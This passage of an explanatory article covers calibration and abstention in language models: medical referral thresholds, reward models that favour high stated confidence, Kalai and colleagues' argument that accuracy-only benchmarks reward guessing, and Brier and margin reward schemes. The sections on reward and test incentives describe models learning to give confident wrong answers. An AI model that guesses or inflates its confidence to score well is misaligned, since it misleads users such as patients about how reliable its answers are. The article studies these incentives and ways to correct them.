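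Testoni and Calixto found a similar pattern with a different measure of confidence. OpenBioLLM 70B was the most accurate of their ten models on questions about procedures, at 71.5%, but its confidence on those questions was the worst calibrated and the least useful for detecting errors among the models they compared.

More medical knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to abstain. MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3 4B, answered 43% of the complete AMBOSS questions correctly, compared with 33% for the general model. When the key fact was missing, MedGemma abstained on 0.4% of questions and the general model on 1.4%. This is weak evidence that medical training reduces abstention, because both rates are very low and Google's medical training also went beyond SFT.

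### Three reasons to be unsure

In an invented example, someone who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot, "Should I stop it before I have a tooth pulled?" The chatbot replies, "I'm not sure." The patient can't tell which of these problems it has:

| Reason for doubt | What would help | A better reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the advice for this drug | A reliable source | "I don't have dependable information about this drug. Keep taking it until your dentist or the doctor who prescribed it tells you otherwise." |
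| The patient left out details | A question | "That depends on which blood thinner you take and why. What is it called, and what is it for?" |
| Doctors have no settled answer | An account of the disagreement | "Studies haven't settled whether skipping that morning's dose is better. Don't skip it on your own. Ask your dentist and prescriber which they recommend for you, and why." |

If a patient asks whether to take the next dose but leaves out the drug's name, a chatbot that answers "I'm not sure" could end a conversation that one more question would have solved. If the evidence is unsettled, the same answer suggests that a better chatbot would know. In each case, the patient still doesn't know whether to take the dose. A percentage has the same weakness, since "60% sure" could describe any of these situations.

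The medical tests cover these three kinds of doubt unevenly. Complete exam questions mostly test the model's medical knowledge, while MedAbstain and SuffiCE test whether it detects missing information in the case. None of them can test the third kind properly, because every question has an answer key. HealthBench includes responding under uncertainty as a theme, but its total score doesn't separate the three kinds.

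SFT could teach a model to respond differently to different causes of uncertainty if the examples matched each reply to the right cause. When the model may lack the knowledge, a developer needs to know what it can recall. When the question may leave out facts about the case, pairs of complete and incomplete cases would work, with a direct answer to the complete one and a clarifying question for the incomplete one. When the evidence may not settle the question, experts need to mark what it leaves unresolved, since a model can repeat one side of a medical dispute in every sample and look certain.

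The same distinctions apply to legal questions. A model may not know a statute, a client may not have said which state they live in, or courts may disagree about what the law means. More information from the client would resolve only the second problem.

### When to refer a patient

As in the chest-tightness example, the decision to refer someone to a clinician depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let $c$ be the chance that an answer is right, $H$ the harm if it is wrong, and $R$ the cost of a referral. For simplicity, suppose that the clinician always gets the answer right. Answering has the lower expected cost when

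$$(1-c)H < R, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > 1-\frac{R}{H}.$$

The table uses invented harms, measured in units of one appointment, so $R$ is 1. The model is 97% confident each time.

| Answer | Harm if wrong | Expected harm of answering | Confidence needed to answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This cream will clear up athlete's foot" | 5 | 0.15 | 80% | Answer |
| "Keep taking your blood thinner" | 20 | 0.6 | 95% | Answer |
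| "Stop taking your blood thinner" | 200 | 6 | 99.5% | Refer |

The last two rows answer the same question. The model needs much more confidence to tell the patient to stop the drug, because wrongly stopping it could lead to a stroke, while wrongly continuing it might cause extra bleeding. Boie and colleagues also note that no single confidence threshold suits every use, because a stricter one withholds more correct answers.

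Overconfidence can reverse these decisions. On the unmodified questions in the tests by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini stated 90% confidence on average but was right 71% of the time. If its advice about the cream were equally overconfident, the expected harm would appear to be 0.5 appointments but actually be about 1.5, enough to justify a referral.

Even a good confidence signal can't meet some accuracy thresholds. When Bentegeac and colleagues selected GPT-4o's most confident answers by token probability, 98% were right. At that accuracy, telling patients to stop a blood thinner would still have an expected harm equivalent to four appointments per patient, so the chatbot should refer every patient.

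## How reinforcement learning and test scoring alter learned caution

The preference or reinforcement learning that usually follows SFT can strengthen or remove the caution a model has learned, depending on what earns the reward. Developers usually consider test scores when choosing rewards and models.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, approximate the effect of one small update as

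$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(z)},$$

where $z$ is a complete response to prompt $x$, $r(z)$ is its reward and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose SFT has taught a model to begin half its answers about the hospital with "Probably". If the plain version earns slightly more, so that each update multiplies its odds by $e^{0.1}$, then after 30 updates the odds are 20 to 1 and only 5% of the answers still have the hedge. With the preference reversed, the hedge would spread just as quickly. The model must already write the hedge sometimes, though, so SFT usually has to come first.

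### Reward models that prefer high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models score confident responses higher regardless of quality. They took prompts that each had a better and a worse response, and added a line to each response stating a confidence from 0 to 10.

When two copies of a response differed only in the confidence score at the end, reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score. This is clear evidence of a bias, and it held for both the better and the worse response in a pair. When the better response had a score of 0 to 3 and the worse one had 7 to 10, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did before the scores were added. These tests covered only numbers at the end of a response, and a reward model might treat words like "probably" differently.

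The evidence that chat models pick up the bias is weaker. On CommonsenseQA, two models gave mostly high confidence scores after preference or reinforcement learning, while their SFT versions used a wider range. Leng and colleagues conclude that PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, harms calibration. But for Llama 3 8B, expected calibration error was lower after PPO than after SFT in nine of twelve comparisons, and for Mistral 7B the error changed by less than two points in most comparisons.

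When Llama answered CommonsenseQA directly, PPO raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.208 to 0.173. The lower error seems to come from better answers. The model was already far too confident after SFT, and if it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence rose only from about 93% to 94%.

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

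$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response with its confidence line removed, $\Delta$ is a running average of past rewards, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If the running average is 1, the adjusted rewards are:

| Reward for the response alone | Model states 90% | Model states 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (above average) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
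| 0 (below average) | −0.8 | 0.6 |

This needs no answer key, which makes it easier to apply, but "above average" depends on the reward model's score, and a persuasive falsehood could qualify. The adjustment is also linear in $s$, so the best number to state is always 0% or 100%, never something in between like 60%. On the same CommonsenseQA test, the method cut Llama's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 but left its AUROC at 0.58. It corrected the overall level of confidence but did almost nothing to help a reader find the wrong answers.

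### Preference collapse

Preference training can also change a model's probabilities without any bias toward confident wording. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute poor calibration after this training to preference collapse. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it means that

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

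The right side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. If 70% of them do, a model that matched their preferences would favour $y_w$ over $y_l$ by 70 to 30, while a collapsed model might favour it by 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues argue that this skew carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, even when that letter is wrong.

Collapse could also make the hedges learned in SFT outdated. A model that learned to write "likely" when 60% of its samples agreed may later give the same answer in 95% of them, even though that answer is no more likely to be right.

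As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues applied more SFT to models that had already been through preference training, using multiple-choice questions from a particular field with the correct letter as the target. This greatly reduced the models' confidence in wrong answers and slightly increased it in right ones. The full method cut ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%, depending on the model.

They also argue that heavier fine-tuning can raise accuracy beyond the point where perfect calibration is possible. For that case, they add a second term to the loss. It groups questions by the model's top confidence, computes each group's accuracy, and pulls confidence toward that accuracy.

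Preference training concentrated the probabilities, and SFT with an answer key spread them out again where the model was wrong. This agrees with the earlier comparison, in which an SFT-only Mistral was better calibrated than its DPO version. But this SFT used multiple-choice questions, so it may not restore lost hedges in ordinary answers.

### Why base models make factual errors

Biased rewards can't be the only cause of confident errors, since base models make them too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that covers both pretraining and the stages after it. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

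The first half of the argument is a theorem about pretraining on text that contains no errors at all. It compares writing a valid response with the easier task of judging whether a given response is valid. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the valid responses and $\mathcal{E}$ the plausible but false ones. A model can act as a judge if anyone who reads its probabilities calls a response valid when its probability exceeds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The test for this judge is half genuine training text and half random errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then the share of the model's own responses that are false satisfies

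$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures a form of miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability the model gives to responses above the threshold and the share of training text those responses make up.

Take the birthday of someone whose date the model has never seen, and suppose that text about birthdays always gives a date:

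- A model that matches such text can only give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365.
- That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge calls every date invalid. It is right about the random errors and wrong about the true date, for an error rate of one half.
- The valid responses are the true date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The gap $\delta$ is zero.
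- The theorem therefore puts the model's error rate at 99.5% or more. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but $\delta$ would be 1 because the text in this example never contains that reply. Pretraining penalizes such a gap, since the model could lower its loss by matching the text more closely.

Kalai and colleagues write that a model that avoids hallucination should be poorly calibrated. They mean that its probabilities won't match its training text, not that its stated confidence won't match its accuracy. A chat model can decline to guess people's birthdays, though such refusals are rare in its training text, and still be right 70% of the time when it says it is "70% sure".

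The next step is to estimate how common such questions are. Alan Turing showed that the share of items in a sample that appear only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people the model has never read about. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like these, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least about that share. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

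Some errors have causes other than rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, probably because it processes text as tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its reasoning and answered correctly that it contains one. Models also generate references to books and articles that don't exist. The argument about rare facts doesn't explain these errors, because publications tend to appear many times in web text. The theorem also doesn't account for falsehoods in real training text.

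### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain on the birthdays it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. "I don't know" then scores the same as an error, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades real chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for one that helps but contains factual errors.

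Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, though it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, because it gave some correct answers that it had previously withheld.

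Test scoring creates the same incentive to guess as Kang and colleagues' first reward scheme, but it works through developers' decisions. Teams use test scores to choose data, methods and which version to release, so they may pass over a model that learned to abstain during SFT for one that didn't.

### A stated penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of

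$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $q$ is above $t$. If the model's answer of 1911 has a 60% chance of being right, and another answer has an 80% chance, the expected scores are:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Score at 60% | Score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

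(The 2025 version mistakenly gives the third penalty as 2.) The model should answer 1911 in the first two rows and abstain in the others. The same rule applies to referring a patient. The 80% threshold for advice about an athlete's foot cream corresponds to a penalty of 4, and the 99.5% threshold for telling someone to stop a blood thinner corresponds to a penalty of 199.

Several national exams have penalized guessing, but stating the penalty in a language model's prompt is newer. When the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores better, and developers can disagree about which setting is fair. A model that can read the penalty can do well at every setting by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. The model answers only when its chance of being right is above the threshold set by the penalty, and it doesn't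 have to state that chance as a percentage.

In the 2026 version, they tested whether such scoring would change which methods look worthwhile. The method they used was simple: a model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They tried it on four leading models in February 2026, using SimpleQA. These shares follow from the published scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding:

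| Right / wrong / abstained | Question alone | With the agreement check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude, but it lowered accuracy for all four, so a team that ranked methods by accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, where it chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

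Stating a penalty of 1 also helped the models without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. They overestimated their chances of being right, even though the prompt stated the rule.

### Objections and replies

The theorem limits only models that match their training text, so it does not support the claim, made by some writers, that language models will always hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, points out that models can abstain. The paper gives the simple example of a program that answers questions stored in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

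OpenAI rejects the more optimistic objection that better models with search tools will stop making errors, so the scoring won't matter. It says some questions have no available answer, however capable the model. When a search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

Kalai and colleagues would change how the main benchmarks are scored rather than add more tests for hallucination, as others propose, because they think a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to report a calibration score next to accuracy, and consider this compatible with changing the scoring. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration scores alone would miss part of the problem, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error.

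The hardest objection to answer is that users don't state penalties. Someone who asks about ibuprofen won't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary questions have the advantage of resembling real use in this respect. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt includes a scoring rule and keep guessing everywhere else. The model in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA* similarly stopped abstaining once the prompt no longer included an invitation to do so. The proposal also scores responses only as right, wrong or abstaining, so it gives no credit for a good hedge and penalizes a dangerous error no more than a trivial one.

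The claim about incentives has been only partly tested. The experiment shows that a cautious method would score better under the new rules. It is still unknown whether developers would then adopt such methods, or whether their models would become more cautious in ordinary use.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A reward can pay for accurate confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has a model state a confidence $p$ with its answer. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, give its reward as

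$$r = y - \lambda\,(y - p)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With a weight of 1, a right answer earns $2p - p^2$ and a wrong one earns $-p^2$. If the answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)\,p^2 = 2pq - p^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The last form shows that honesty pays best, since any gap between $p$ and $q$ lowers the reward. For the answer 1911, with a 60% chance of being right:

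| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

An ordinary reward for correctness would average 0.6 in every row, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one number over another.

The reward also has to favor correct answers. A model that states its true chance $q$ of being correct has an expected reward of $q^2$, which rises as its answers become more likely to be correct. Without the correctness term, it could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Too large a weight $\lambda$ on the Brier term can also make a wrong answer score better than a plausible one. With $\lambda$ at 2, the expected reward is $2q^2 - q$, which is −0.12 for an answer with a 30% chance of being correct and 0 for one that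 is certainly wrong. Weights of 1 or less avoid this problem.

Guo and colleagues trained a model with this reward at a weight of 1, and compared it with SFT and with rescaling on five sets of factual questions:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers given over 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Confidence rescaled for each input | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
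| SFT on a partial-credit score | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| SFT on four confidence levels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Most of the change a reader would notice came from SFT, which cut the share of wrong answers given with high confidence from 88.5% to under 9%. Reinforcement learning lowered that share only a little further, but it brought stated confidence much closer to actual accuracy. It also raised accuracy, whereas SFT lowered it.

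The comparison probably overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning. In experiments by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, SFT with better targets reached much lower ECEs on familiar datasets, so SFT's higher ECE here may be due more to the targets than to the method. The main comparison also doesn't include a model trained on correctness alone, which might have gained as much accuracy.

A model that is right a quarter of the time can look much better on both confidence measures just by stating low confidence. Guo and colleagues' model did more than lower its stated confidence. In a separate evaluation, it was right 35.8% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.166, better than the 0.230 it would have scored by stating 35.8% for every answer.

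### Flagging doubt during reasoning

A confidence score at the end arrives after the model has committed to an answer. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a second version to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, where a program could pause it and run a search. The rewards were:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the model earns $7q - 2$ on average when it doesn't flag uncertainty and $3.5q$ when it does. Flagging earns more when $q$ is below about 57%, so the rewards create a confidence threshold, although nobody states it to the model.

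After training, the model included a marker with 59% of its wrong answers, up from 38%. Guo and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the model's internal state around the marker to decide when to search. The trained model and classifier together sent 88% of wrong answers to a search, compared with 15% for the original model.

Accuracy across six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5% after training, but better answer formatting may explain the gain. The original model ended with a properly marked answer only 59% of the time, while the trained model almost always did. If the grader counted responses without a properly marked answer as wrong, accuracy among the remaining responses was about 30% before training and 29% after.

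When each version could search once before answering again, the two did about equally well:

| | Accuracy | Share of questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Original model, always searching | 28.4% | 100% |
| Trained on a final confidence score | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Trained on the marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |

The final score needed fewer searches, but only the marker shows where the reasoning became doubtful. A chatbot could look up a drug interaction at that point, before it goes on to defend a guess.

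Training on the final score left the model's internal representations almost unchanged, which suggests that the model already had the signal and learned to report it. Training on the marker required larger changes in the later layers.

### Rewarding a margin instead of a number

Wang and colleagues are less convinced by the Brier reward. When they varied its weight on mathematics problems, they mostly traded accuracy for calibration. They propose rewarding the model for being more confident at good points in its reasoning than at bad ones:

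1. Stop the reasoning at several points and make the model answer several times from each.
2. Record the share of those answers that are right.
3. Train a small network, called a probe, to predict that share from the model's internal state. Its prediction is the confidence at that point.
4. Average the confidence over the points where at least half the answers were right, and subtract the average over the other points.
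5. Add this margin to the reward for a correct final answer.

Suppose the shares at four points are 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%, and the probe gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The margin is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20. If the probe instead gave 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the margin would be 0.60. The reward depends only on this gap, so it doesn't penalize numbers that are all somewhat too high or too low.

Starting from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they compared the methods on five sets of mathematics problems and, without further training, on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions:

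| Accuracy / ECE | Mathematics | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning (probe) | 54.3% / 0.101 | 44.8% / 0.177 |
| Reward for correctness only (probe) | 62.1% / 0.130 | 47.6% / 0.110 |
| Brier reward (stated confidence) | 61.0% / 0.189 | 37.6% / 0.562 |
| Margin reward (probe) | 61.8% / 0.091 | 47.9% / 0.102 |

On mathematics, rewarding only correctness raised accuracy but worsened calibration. The margin reward restored calibration and kept nearly all the accuracy. Its lead over the Brier reward is harder to interpret, because a probe measured the margin-trained model's confidence, while the Brier-trained model stated its own. The model trained only for correctness also beat the Brier version once it had a probe, so some of the advantage comes from reading the internal state. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the Brier version was the better calibrated of the two, with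 an ECE of 0.065 against 0.133.

These results conflict with Guo and colleagues' success with the same kind of reward, though one team trained on factual questions and the other on long mathematical reasoning. The Brier reward has one clear advantage for a patient, since the answer itself includes the model's confidence. The margin method leaves the text unchanged, so an app would have to display the probe's number.

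### What developers disclose

The SimpleQA results show how differently developers have balanced answering and abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1%. When the prompt told Claude to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it could answer only about a quarter of the questions it had declined. Most of its abstentions were therefore justified if a model should answer only when it is at least 50% likely to be right. But Claude's caution didn't make up for its missing knowledge, and when each error lost a point, Gemini still scored 0.43 to Claude's 0.07.

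Newer models have since replaced these, but developers' policies remain loose. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but assign no weights to these outcomes. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Under that score, a model benefits from answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, a threshold that is reasonable for trivia but far too low for a drug dose.

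Developers rarely report calibration in their technical reports and model cards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed these documents for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All included results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration. An exception is the 2023 GPT-4 report, which included plots showing good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Without such results for each training stage, outsiders can measure how often a commercial model abstains, but they can't tell whether it learned to do so from example answers or from rewards. To study that, they have to rely on models released at each stage of training, such as Olmo 2.
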